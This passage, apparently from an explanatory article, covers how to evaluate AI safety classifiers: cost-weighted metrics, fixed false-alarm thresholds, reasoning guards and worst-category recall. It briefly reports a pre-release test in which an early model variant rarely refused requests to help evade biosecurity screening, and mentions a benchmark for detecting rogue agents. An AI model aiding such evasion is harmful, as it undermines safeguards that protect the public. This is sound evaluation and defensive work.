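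Lombardo and colleagues showed that accuracy on data rebalanced to contain equal numbers of dangerous and harmless items matches total cost only if a miss counts as much as N/P false alarms. Here N is the number of harmless items in the real traffic and P is the number of dangerous ones. The ratio is 99 in the invented service. It would be 1,999 for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI estimated at one in 2,000. A balanced benchmark therefore weights a miss by how rare the danger is, regardless of how much harm the miss does.

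However, Weighted Accuracy doesn't help to choose between A and B, because it weights all misses equally. A misses fewer messages with the same number of false alarms, so it scores higher at every value of R. Lombardo and colleagues tested how much this simplification matters, using data on phone customers who might leave and borrowers who might default. They generated random sets of predictions and ranked them by Weighted Accuracy and by a true cost that varied from customer to customer. The two rankings agreed closely in nearly all conditions, but diverged when 2% or fewer of the customers brought in at least 60% of the revenue.

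Lethal harm falls well within that problem area. In the invented service, severe messages are 1% of the dangerous ones but carry 91% of their weight at w = 1,000. The remedy is to weight each item separately. If a false alarm and a mild miss each have a weight of 1 and a severe miss has a weight of 1,000, A scores 94.4% and B scores 99.5%. Both scores look high because they include 990,000 harmless messages, but the total weight of A's errors is about 12 times that of B's.

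### Two older metrics with stated prices

Researchers in other fields have published their prices for decades. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has run tests of speaker recognition since 1996. A system hears a recording and decides whether a particular person is speaking. NIST scores it with a detection cost function:

cost = C_miss × P_target × miss rate + C_FA × (1 − P_target) × false-alarm rate

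C_miss and C_FA are the weights given to the two errors, and P_target is the assumed probability that the person is speaking. P_target is part of the stated scenario and need not match the test data, so a test set can contain many target recordings while the score still describes a use in which they are rare. The same method would suit safety classifiers.

NIST (2010) lists its older settings, in which a miss cost 10, a false alarm cost 1 and the target probability was 0.01. For the main test that year it replaced them with equal costs and a probability of 0.001. NIST (2024) again sets both costs at 1, and averages the results for probabilities of 0.01 and 0.005. It divides the cost by that of the better of two policies that ignore the recording, always accepting or always rejecting. With the 2024 settings, this simplifies to

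normalized cost = miss rate + β × false-alarm rate

where β is 99 for the first probability and 199 for the second. A score above 1 means that the system does worse than one that never listens. With β = 99, Classifier A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.30, so A wins again, because the function has only one price for a miss.

NIST derives a threshold from the stated error weights and applies it to the scores that participants submit. It then compares the resulting weighted error with the lowest that any threshold would have given. A large gap means that a system ranks recordings well but its scores are badly calibrated. Few reports on guard models make that distinction.

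Speaker recognition tests don't charge for delay, but a flag on someone's last message before a suicide attempt may come too late to help. Losada, Crestani and Parapar (2017), in *eRISK 2017*, describe a competition to identify depressed people from their social media posts as early as possible. They scored it with ERDE, the early risk detection error, which charges 1 for a miss, 0.1296 for a false alarm and nothing for correctly passing over a healthy user. A correct alert costs between 0 and 1, depending on the number of posts, k, that the system read first:

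cost of a correct alert = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o))

The parameter o sets the number of posts at which the penalty rises fastest. With o = 5, an alert after five posts gets a penalty of 0.5, and one after ten posts gets 0.99, almost the same as a miss.

A miss counts as much as about 7.7 false alarms under these weights. Losada and colleagues wanted misses to count more so that a system couldn't score well by never raising an alert, and they set the weight of a false alarm to the share of test users who were depressed, 52 out of 401. The weight therefore reflects how common depression was in their data, as with accuracy on a balanced test set.

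The penalty for delay also worked oddly. Systems received each user's posts in ten chunks, and the depressed users had about 360 posts on average, so the first chunk for such a user contained about 36. With o = 5, even an alert after the first chunk would be penalized as much as a miss. With o = 50, the penalty would be almost 0 after the first chunk and almost 1 after the second. Different entries won under the two settings. *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media* (2018) identified several problems with ERDE and proposed an F1 weighted by delay instead. Penalizing lateness is still a good idea, but the penalty should depend on how quickly someone could intervene, which a count of posts doesn't measure.

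### When the price is uncertain

Few operators could say whether a severe miss is 500 or 5,000 times as bad as a mild one, but they often don't need to. To choose between A and B, they only need to decide whether it is more or less than 25.6 times as bad, and most people would find that easy when the comparison is between a death and an insult.

Cost curves extend this idea to a range of relative weights for the two errors. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Technical Note*, describe a plot of loss against a horizontal axis that runs from 0, where only false alarms matter, to 1, where only misses do. Each threshold gives a straight line from the false-alarm rate on the left to the miss rate on the right. The lowest line at each point forms the optimal cost curve, which shows the lowest loss the classifier can achieve if the operator always chooses the best threshold. Plotting these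 curves for two classifiers shows at which weights one overtakes the other. With w on the horizontal axis instead, the costs of A's and B's misses are straight lines that cross at 25.6.

An operator who wants a single number has to average over the possible values of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The H-measure, Hand's alternative to AUC, does this with the same weights for every classifier. Hand originally suggested default weights centred on treating the two errors as equally bad. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) changed this default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* after hearing from researchers whose positive cases were as rare as 0.03%. The new default gives the most weight to the severity ratio at which missing every dangerous item is as bad as flagging every harmless one. With 1,000 honest card payments for every fraudulent one, one miss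 is as bad as 1,000 false alarms at that ratio.

The new default is still too mild for lethal harm because it spreads its weight over a very wide range of severity ratios. In the invented service, the weight peaks where one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms. But only about 2% of the weight is on higher ratios, and about a quarter is on cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend that researchers also report results with weights based on their own knowledge of the problem, and these are the results to look at for a safety classifier. They give a formula for centring the weights on a best guess and narrowing their spread.

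Flores and colleagues take a similar approach with the Brier score (mean squared error), which gives every cost proportion from 0 to 1 the same weight. Medical statisticians had objected that this includes proportions no doctor would consider, so Flores and colleagues derived a version that averages only over a plausible range. For example, the ordinary Brier score gives less than 1% of its weight to the range where a miss is between 100 and 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, while a version bounded to that range gives it all of the weight. They did the same for log loss, another score for probabilities, whose ordinary form already gives more weight to extreme cost proportions.

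Lombardo and colleagues average Weighted Accuracy over a range of weights and call the result Expected Weighted Accuracy. An operator can average severity-weighted recall the same way. Suppose the operator thinks w is equally likely to be 10, 100 or 1,000. A's average weighted recall is then 67%, and B's is 89%. The H-measure averages the losses first and then divides by an average reference loss. With the total weight of the dangerous messages as the reference, that method gives 52% for A and 94% for B. The results differ from the first method's because the highest weight dominates the total. An operator mainly worried that the true weight might be very high would probably prefer the second method.

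Operators can also narrow down how many false alarms a miss should count for by ranking hypothetical classifiers. Lombardo and colleagues use five: one that flags everything, one that flags nothing, and three that get a fixed share of items wrong. With a prevalence of 5% and a share of 60%, their ranking implies that a miss should count for between 11.4 and 12.7 false alarms. This range depends heavily on the share. At 50% the same ranking gives a range of 9.5 to 19, and at 70% no number is consistent with it, so the method is better for ruling out extreme values than for finding the right one.

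### If a miss had infinite cost

If a miss counts as infinitely bad, as it might for people who refuse to put a number on a death, the threshold C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN) falls to zero, and the service has to flag every message with any chance of being dangerous. No classifier can rule out danger completely, so the service would flag all 1,000,000 messages whichever classifier it used. Elkan's matrix gives the same result when C_FP is zero.

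In practice, operators don't flag everything, so they always give a severe miss some finite weight, even if they have never stated it. Suppose again that a mild miss counts the same as a false alarm, and that a severe miss counts as w false alarms. Flagging everything then gives a weighted error total of 990,000, and flagging nothing gives 9,900 + 100w. An operator who would rather switch the classifier off than flag everything is treating a severe miss as less than 9,801 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who prefers Classifier B to flagging everything accepts 2 severe misses and 1,980 mild ones to avoid 989,010 false alarms, which puts w below about 494,000. If they also prefer B to A, w is above 25.6.

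## Fixing the false-alarm rate and reporting recall

Many operators would rather not assign even a rough numerical weight to a missed threat to life. They may find it easier to decide how many false alarms they can tolerate. That limit might depend on how many flags their reviewers can read or how many ordinary requests they are willing to refuse. Anthropic has used the second method to set a threshold. Operators can then compare classifiers by their recall at that limit, without deciding how many missed insults are as bad as one missed threat to life.

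### The Neyman–Pearson rule

The approach comes from statistics. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out how to choose a test when one kind of error has to stay below a fixed rate. For a safety classifier, the problem is to get the highest recall while flagging no more than a share α of harmless messages. Their result implies that the best rule flags a message when

P(message | dangerous) / P(message | harmless) > c

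The numerator is how common such a message is among dangerous messages, and the denominator is how common it is among harmless ones. The cutoff c is the value that makes the false-alarm rate equal α.

Flagging a certain kind of message raises recall in proportion to the ratio's numerator and raises the false-alarm rate in proportion to its denominator. The ratio is therefore the recall gained per unit increase in the false-alarm rate, and the best policy is to flag the kinds of message with the highest ratios first and stop when the false-alarm rate reaches its limit.

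The rule doesn't depend on prevalence or severity. A classifier that ranks messages correctly by their probability of being dangerous also ranks them by this ratio, so the operator only has to find the right threshold on its score.

### Setting the threshold

To measure recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, an evaluator might run the classifier on 10,000 harmless messages and set the threshold at the 101st-highest score, so that 100 messages score above it. The evaluator then runs the classifier on dangerous messages and counts the share that score above the same threshold. But if 300 of the harmless messages tie at the classifier's maximum score, no threshold can flag only some of them, so the classifier has to flag nothing and its recall is zero.

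Some models only answer yes or no, so they have no threshold to adjust. *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity screen for AI-assisted genome design, instead adjusts its own threshold to match each language model's number of false alarms. DeepSeek-v4-flash caught 78% of the dangerous records it assessed, with 12 false alarms. The screen caught 100% with the same number of false alarms. The comparison is not exact, because the model did not engage with about a third of the records.

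The threshold should be set on one sample of harmless messages and tested on another, because its false-alarm rate will usually differ slightly between samples. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes, which are simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. They split their harmless prompts into two such samples in 1,000 different ways and set each threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. They then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold.

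The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For the invented service, that would raise the number of false alarms from about 10,000 to about 150,000. AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, so an operator who monitored only AUC would not have noticed these changes.

Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts fixed the false-alarm rate in all nine comparisons from the study's first phase, but those prompts must really be harmless. When Shire and Kim slipped ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a reference set of 1,000, the probes flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Ten prompts are 1% of the set, so they used up the whole false-alarm allowance and pushed the threshold above almost everything else. Labelling mistakes in a benchmark could do similar damage,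 because a harmful message wrongly labelled harmless is likely to get a high score.

### Recall at a fixed precision

Some evaluators fix precision instead and report, for example, recall at 90% precision. This is useful to reviewers, who want to know how much of their queue is real. But precision depends on how common danger is. If π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

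precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here πr is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags correctly, and (1 − π)f is the share that it flags wrongly.

On a test set that is half harmful, a classifier with 95% recall and a 10.6% false-alarm rate has 90% precision. On the invented service, where 1% of messages are harmful, its precision would be about 8%, but its false-alarm rate would still be 10.6% if the harmless messages were similar to those in the test set. The false-alarm rate is therefore the better figure to carry over from a benchmark to real traffic, and an operator who knows the prevalence can calculate the precision from it.

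In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) built a test of guard models from Taiwanese users' prompts and posts. About 7% of their data was unsafe, which they consider close to real use, but they raised the share to 20% for the test. Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 84% on this test. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision at the original 7% would be about 62%.

### When danger is rare

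The gap is much larger for the rarest harms. The table shows results for a classifier that catches 95% of dangerous messages and flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Prevalence | Precision | False-alarm rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (a balanced benchmark) | 99% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 (the invented service) | 49% | 0.96% |
| 1 in 2,000 (OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal thoughts) | 4.5% | 0.048% |
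| 1 in 100,000 | 0.095% | 0.00095% |

At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, roughly a thousandth of its current value. An operator would not see this problem in the benchmark result, because 99% of the same classifier's flags are correct on balanced data.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI agents that go rogue, includes this calculation for its test set, where the prevalence is 8.1%. A language-model judge had a recall of 95.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, which gives a precision of 60%. A detector called StaticGuard had a recall of 86% but flagged 78% of the harmless cases, so only 9% of its alerts were right. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the judge's alerts would be right.

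### How reasoning affects recall at 1%

The most detailed study of safety classifiers at low false-alarm rates is *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025), from Apple. It tests whether a model classifies better if it writes out its reasoning first. The two tasks are judging whether a user's prompt or a model's response is safe, and detecting hallucinations, meaning answers that the supplied documents do not support.

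They compared each model's performance with and without reasoning. Five were standard language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and three were reasoning models: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They turned off reasoning in these three by inserting an empty reasoning section. They also tested models trained specifically for each task, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained on safety data from GuardReasoner, the reasoning guard.

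For the score, they took the probability that the model gave to the word "Unsafe" as opposed to "Safe," or to the equivalent labels for hallucinations. They measured accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, then raised the threshold until the false-alarm rate was no more than 1% and measured recall. The safety results are averages over nine test sets, weighted by size. These are the figures for the specially trained safety classifier:

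| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at 5% false alarms | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at 3% false alarms | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 0.1% false alarms | 3.7% | 19.8% |

Someone who chose this model's setting by accuracy would turn reasoning on and, at a 1% false-alarm rate, miss about two-thirds of the cases the model would otherwise catch. Across both tasks, in 19 comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning, reasoning improved average accuracy in 16 and reduced average recall at that false-alarm rate in all 19, although some of the reductions were small.

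AUC gives the right order for the safety classifier in the table, but it is also unreliable. Lynx-8B, a hallucination detector, had a higher AUC with reasoning than without it (0.876 against 0.843) but lower recall at a 1% false-alarm rate (35% against 46%). Good performance at false-alarm rates that no operator would accept can raise AUC enough to hide poor performance at 1%.

#### Confident errors

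Chegini and colleagues trace the loss to highly confident errors. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for messages the model misclassified. At the default threshold, the specially trained classifier flagged 76.9% of the harmful items and 15.3% of the harmless ones. Meeting a 1% limit on the false-alarm rate required removing about 14 of every 15 false alarms. Many of these scored as high as the correct flags, so raising the threshold enough to remove them also removed most of the correct flags. On two of the nine test sets, recall fell to zero. Without reasoning, errors tended to have more moderate scores, so raising the threshold removed more of them.

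The researchers also stopped the reasoning at successive points and recorded the probability of "Unsafe." For one harmless prompt, it rose from 9% to 99%. The average over many false alarms rose too, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they had selected cases that ended in a false alarm. Scores in such cases would tend to rise towards the end even if reasoning lowered as many scores as it raised.

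Reasoning does not always lower recall. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, it raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. The model's initial false-alarm rate there was only 2.4%, so the threshold did not have to move far. Averaging the scores from the modes with and without reasoning raised recall further, to 79.2%. The researchers recommend this combination, though it was not always best on the safety tests. For Qwen2.5-32B, it gave a recall of 33.0%, compared with 36.1% without reasoning.

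Two other remedies helped less. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if at least 90% certain raised QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% with reasoning on, but reasoning still did worse overall than no reasoning. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked poorly compared with reading the word probabilities, with recall of 10.0% instead of 30.6% when reasoning was off. On several test sets, stated confidence gave a recall of zero, probably because the model used too few distinct numbers.

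### A small classifier against a reasoning guard

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found a similar gap. Na trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that reads the whole text at once and outputs labels without generating text. Its average F1 was 82.90, against 82.05 for a version of GuardReasoner with about 1.2 billion parameters. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8%, more than four times GuardReasoner's 10.1%.

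Rescaling GuardReasoner's scores with an increasing function would not close the gap, because it would leave the order of the messages unchanged, and recall at a fixed false-alarm rate depends only on that order. Rescaling can often fix ordinary miscalibration, so this is a different problem. A problem with the order also fits the scores in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, nearly all of which were zero or one.

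Na agrees with Chegini and colleagues that a reasoning guard can have a good average and poor recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, but they give different accounts of what reasoning does. Na found that the guard's confidence barely changed while it wrote its reasoning, and that regenerating the reasoning changed the verdict on only about 5% of inputs. On this account, the model has mostly decided before it starts reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with a score that climbs from 9% to 99%.

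The difference between 44.8% and 10.1% also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models differ in design and original training. Na did isolate it by testing a single Llama model with and without reasoning, but reported only F1, which was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. The comparisons in *Reasoning's Razor* are better evidence that reasoning itself reduces recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. The two studies are not fully independent, since the safety classifiers in both were trained on GuardReasoner's data.

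### Rankings that change with the measure

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model for finance, medicine and law, where technical terms can hide harmful requests. The paper reports F1 and recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, on its own test and on public ones. The table shows some of the results for judging models' responses, in percent.

| Guard model | Own test: F1 | Own test: recall at 1% | Own test: recall at 5% | Public tests: F1 | Public tests: recall at 1% | Public tests: recall at 5% |
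|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 92.7 | 64.2 | 86.6 | 78.5 | 30.7 | 55.1 |
| WildGuard | 77.4 | 64.2 | 82.0 | 78.8 | 28.6 | 57.9 |
| MD-Judge | 81.4 | 56.8 | 82.9 | 78.2 | 31.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 84.2 | 48.1 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 32.0 | 52.5 |
| Aegis-Guard (Defensive) | 87.2 | 34.0 | 69.4 | 65.3 | 6.1 | 27.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 9.3 | 36.3 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 18.6 | 37.2 |

On the specialist test, ExpGuard leads WildGuard by 15 points on F1, but the two tie on recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. ExpGuard's advantage is clearer on prompts, where its recall at 1% is 86.2% against WildGuard's 67.0%. On the public tests, Llama Guard 3 is about 12 points behind the leaders on F1 but narrowly first on recall at 1%, while Aegis-Guard has almost the same F1 as Llama Guard 3 but only a fifth of its recall at 1%.

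ShieldGemma's F1 on the specialist test is only 9.3 because its default threshold is far too high for this material. With a lower threshold, it would catch 58.5% of the harmful responses at a 5% false-alarm rate. Reporting recall at a fixed false-alarm rate separates a classifier that ranks responses badly from one that only needs a different threshold, which an operator can set.

Small differences in these figures may mean little. One of the public tests, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit allows two false alarms, and a single odd prompt can move the threshold. The results also use thresholds fitted to each test set separately, as do those in *Reasoning's Razor*. An operator has to use one threshold on mixed traffic, so could well do worse.

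All three studies show that a classifier's average score is a poor guide to its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. That lesson should hold for newer models, but the rankings may not, because the models tested are now old. Choi and colleagues compared ExpGuard with guards that mostly date from 2023 and 2024, and the models in *Reasoning's Razor* are from 2024 and 2025. Chu and colleagues tested some newer guards, but only at their default settings, where false-alarm rates ranged from below 1% for NVIDIA's NemoGuard to 7.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Those results do not show which guard would have the highest recall at the same false-alarm rate.

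A 1% limit is also loose for rare harms. In *Reasoning's Razor*, the safety classifier without reasoning lost half its recall when the limit went from 1% to 0.1%. None of the three studies reports results near 0.001%. At that rate, a test would need about 100,000 harmless items to produce one false alarm on average, and the public test sets that Choi and colleagues used have about 3,000 items or fewer.

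### Official accuracy standards

Regulators could set the same false-alarm rate for everyone. The UK's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, require online services to use accredited technology to detect terrorism or child sexual abuse material. The technology has to meet "minimum standards of accuracy" that the government approves on Ofcom's advice (Online Safety Act, *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services*).

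Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) requires developers to evaluate their technology using the false positive rate "and other appropriate performance metrics," but does not fix an error rate. Developers must also show that the technology suits its intended setting. The draft defines the false positive rate but not recall or the miss rate. Assessors grade the developer's evidence, giving 5 points for a robust and comprehensive answer, 1 point for an answer with notable limitations and 0 for a missing or misleading one. A technology needs 80% of the available points on performance metrics, at least 40% on every other objective, and at least 60% overall and for each of four broad principles.

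These scores measure how good the evidence is, so two tools with quite different false-alarm rates could both pass. This flexibility is arguably reasonable, because a rate that suits a small forum could overwhelm a service with a billion messages a day. But the word "accuracy" in the title could lead people to expect a guaranteed level of performance, which the draft does not set. In September, the government published the standards themselves, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

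### The price hidden in the limit

Critics can object that this approach still implicitly weighs misses against false alarms. Suppose that doubling Classifier B's false alarms from 990 to 1,980 would catch one of its two remaining severe cases and nothing else. An operator who keeps the limit at 0.1% is treating that severe miss as less bad than 990 false alarms. If doubling A's false alarms would catch 30 of its 60 missed severe cases, an operator who keeps the same limit is treating each of those misses as less bad than 33 false alarms. One limit can therefore imply very different weights for the same harm, which is similar to Hand's objection to AUC.

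The limit also doesn't adjust for changes in prevalence. If threats to life became ten times as common during a crisis, an operator who weighed the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms would lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, while one who followed a fixed limit would leave it unchanged.

Fixing the false-alarm rate and reporting recall still makes sense when the limit on false alarms is real. If a team can read only so many flags, it can't catch more cases by accepting more false alarms, however highly it values a life. But many limits, such as 1%, are round numbers chosen out of habit. An operator can check such a limit by estimating how many more severe cases a looser one would catch and deciding whether they justify the extra false alarms.

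A more serious objection is that recall at a fixed false-alarm rate still counts every miss equally, so A scores higher than B even though A misses 60 severe cases. Evaluators can address this by keeping the false-alarm limit and also reporting recall on severe cases, which is 98% for B and 40% for A. None of the three studies reports severe-case recall, because their labels only separate safe from unsafe.

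Making severe recall the target would also change how a classifier should rank messages. Under the Neyman–Pearson rule, it would rank them by how many times more common they are among severe cases than among harmless ones. An obvious insult would move down, because people planning suicide rarely write one, and "I won't need my things after Friday" would move up.

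## Judging a classifier by its worst category

Besides recall on severe cases, an evaluator can calculate recall for each kind of harm, each language or each type of conversation, and judge the classifier by the lowest figure. The argument for this is that high recall in one category does not make up for low recall in another. High recall on English insults does not help someone who writes about suicide in Thai, and someone who wants to misuse a chatbot can look for the subject on which its classifier is weakest.

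### Worst-slice recall

A slice is a subset of the test data, such as all the messages in one language. Worst-slice recall is the lowest recall on any slice. If the slices are mild and severe cases, Classifier A scores 40% and Classifier B scores 80%, so B ranks higher even though the metric uses no severity weights.

Evaluators usually slice a test set by kind of harm, severity, language and context. Context can mean whether the text is a request, an answer or a model's reasoning, or whether a message stands alone or comes late in a long conversation. Combining ten kinds of harm with four severity levels and 20 languages makes 800 slices, most of which would be nearly empty in any existing test set.

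The minimum treats all slices as equally important, so it can favor a classifier that misses more severe cases. B's score of 80% is its recall on mild cases, and the 98 severe cases it catches don't affect it. A classifier that caught 81% of the mild cases and 81% of the severe ones would beat B on worst-slice recall, but it would miss 19 messages that could lead to a death, while B misses 2. An operator can avoid this by setting a separate minimum recall for each slice, for example 95% for severe cases and 70% for mild ones. B would meet both requirements, while the other classifier would fail the one for severe cases.

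### Slices that nobody listed

Much of the concern about weak slices comes from medicine. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines models that look good on average but fail on an important group of patients that the labels don't identify. One model looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and had an overall AUC of 0.87. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for untreated cases, where patients had the most to lose from a missed diagnosis.

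Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label them, which is thorough but expensive and limited to what the experts think of. A person can look through the model's errors for a pattern, which is how the researchers noticed the chest drains. Or a program can group similar items automatically and check whether some groups have more errors than others, though a person still has to work out what the items in a high-error group have in common.

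All three depend on the test data. If a benchmark has no veiled farewell messages, neither a person nor a program can use it to find out whether a guard misses them. Real traffic does contain them, but operators mostly review what their classifier flagged, so they rarely see its misses.

A slice can also stay hidden when the evaluator divides the data the wrong way. Suppose the invented service sorts its 10,000 harmful messages into ten equal topics, each with 990 mild cases and 10 severe ones. A's recall is about 94% in every topic and B's is about 80%, so worst-slice recall by topic favours A, even though A misses 60 of the 100 severe cases.

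A recent test of an OpenAI model revealed a weakness that a general biology score could easily have hidden, which shows why the choice of categories matters. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tests models on requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that rarely refused these requests when OpenAI's separate biology classifiers were off. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused more often under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

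#### Training for the worst group

Developers can train for the worst group as well as test for it. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) trained models to minimize the highest average loss in any group, whereas ordinary training minimizes the average over all items. Their method keeps increasing the weight on the groups with the highest losses. In one of their tests, which was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, a model with ordinary training was right about 95% of the time overall but only about 41% of the time on blond men, who made up less than 1% of the training data.

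The new objective did little on its own because a large network can memorize its training data, which brings its loss close to zero in every group and leaves nothing to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues had to limit memorization by stopping training early or penalizing large parameters. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across their three tasks. A guard trained on a few hundred severe messages could memorize them in the same way, so its recall on those messages is a poor predictor of its recall on new ones. The method also requires group labels during training, so it can't directly improve accuracy on a group that nobody labeled.

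### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a measure from finance that doesn't require a list of slices. It is the average loss over the worst given fraction of cases. With n items and a fraction α, let k = αn and sort the losses from largest to smallest. Then

CVaR = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_k) / k

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave an equivalent form that is easier to minimize:

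CVaR = the minimum, over c, of c + (1/k) × Σ max(L − c, 0)

The sum runs over all n items. The best c is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction, so the formula equals that loss plus the average amount by which the worst items' losses exceed it.

The CVaR at α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the items, so no group that makes up at least that fraction can have a higher average loss. A low CVaR at 1% therefore limits the average loss in every slice that contains at least 1% of the items, including slices nobody has thought of.

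This guarantee adds no information beyond the miss rate if every miss has a loss of 1 and every catch a loss of 0. CVaR is then the miss rate divided by α, capped at 1. A misses 5.55% of the harmful messages and B misses 19.8%, so the worst 1% of outcomes are all misses for both, and both score 1. A larger α wouldn't help, because once α exceeds the miss rate, CVaR is just the miss rate divided by α.

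CVaR becomes informative when losses vary with severity. Let a mild miss have a loss of 1 and a severe miss a loss of 24. The worst 1% of the 10,000 harmful messages is 100 messages. For A, these are 60 severe misses and 40 mild ones, so the average loss is (60 × 24 + 40) / 100 = 14.8. For B, they are 2 severe misses and 98 mild ones, so the average loss is (2 × 24 + 98) / 100 = 1.46.

| Harmful messages included | A's average loss | B's average loss |
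|---|---|---|
| Worst 0.02% (2 messages) | 24 | 24 |
| Worst 1% (100) | 14.8 | 1.46 |
| Worst 5% (500) | 3.76 | 1.09 |
| Worst 20% (2,000) | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| All 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Classifier A has a slightly lower average loss than B over all harmful messages, but its average loss over the worst 1% (CVaR at 1%) is ten times B's. B has the lower CVaR at 1% for any severe weight above 1, but it has the lower overall average only when that weight is above about 25.6. An operator who compares the classifiers on the worst 1% therefore only has to judge a severe miss worse than a mild one to prefer B.

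However, choosing a fraction replaces part of the choice of weight. At a weight of 24, B wins for fractions between 0.02% and about 19%, and A wins above that. The population also matters, because the worst 1% of all 1,000,000 messages is 10,000 messages, enough to include every error either classifier makes, so A would win again. CVaR also needs a severity for every item. If nobody has labelled the severe messages, both classifiers score 1 again.

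### What category tables reveal

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *POLY-GUARD*, one of the largest tests with detailed categories, which has more than 100,000 items. They extracted more than 1,000 safety rules in over 400 categories from more than 150 policy documents, such as platform guidelines and laws. They used language models with weak safety training to write items that broke a particular rule, along with harmless items on the same subject.

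Kang and colleagues ran 19 guards on 12 subject areas. The averages in this table give each area equal weight.

| Guard model | Average recall | Lowest recall | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 82.0% | 54.6% | Code generation |
| WildGuard | 75.5% | 50.3% | Code generation |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 70.0% | 50.7% | Law |
| LLM Guard | 66.7% | 33.1% | Code generation |
| Aegis Defensive | 66.2% | 36.2% | Law |
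| Llama Guard 2 | 53.5% | 31.4% | Education |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 47.5% | 43.9% | Education |

WildGuard caught 90.2% of the violations based on the EU's data protection law but only about half of those in code generation. Law was one of the areas where Aegis Defensive failed, but it was Llama Guard 2's best area, with a recall of 86.6%. An operator therefore could not guess a guard's weak area from its average.

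Worst-slice recall can mislead when classifiers have different false-alarm rates, as the last row shows. The small Llama Guard 3 has a better worst slice than LLM Guard or Aegis Defensive, but it does no better than chance. Its F1 and recall imply that in every area, only about half of its flags were correct, and half of the data were harmful. Flipping a coin for each item would give a worst-slice recall of about 50%, and flagging everything would give 100%. Evaluators therefore need to equalize false-alarm rates before comparing worst slices. Kang and colleagues could not do this for every guard because some commercial services return a verdict without a score.

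Very low recall in a category may also mean that the category lies outside the classifier's job. OpenAI's text moderation model had a recall of zero in five of the 12 areas, including finance and law, but OpenAI built it to detect content such as hate and violence, not insider trading. Its zero recall in finance is a fair reason for a bank not to use it alone, but isn't evidence that it is bad at detecting threats.

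The gaps were larger between finer categories. On rules based on Instagram's policies, the average F1 across all the guards was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. Newer versions of a guard could also do worse in one category while improving overall. Llama Guard's average F1 on these rules rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, but its F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth.

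#### Catching an item and naming the harm

The figures in any category table also depend on what counts as a catch. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on a moderation data set that OpenAI released. The table gives recall in percent for two of them, both now several versions old.

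| Label | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
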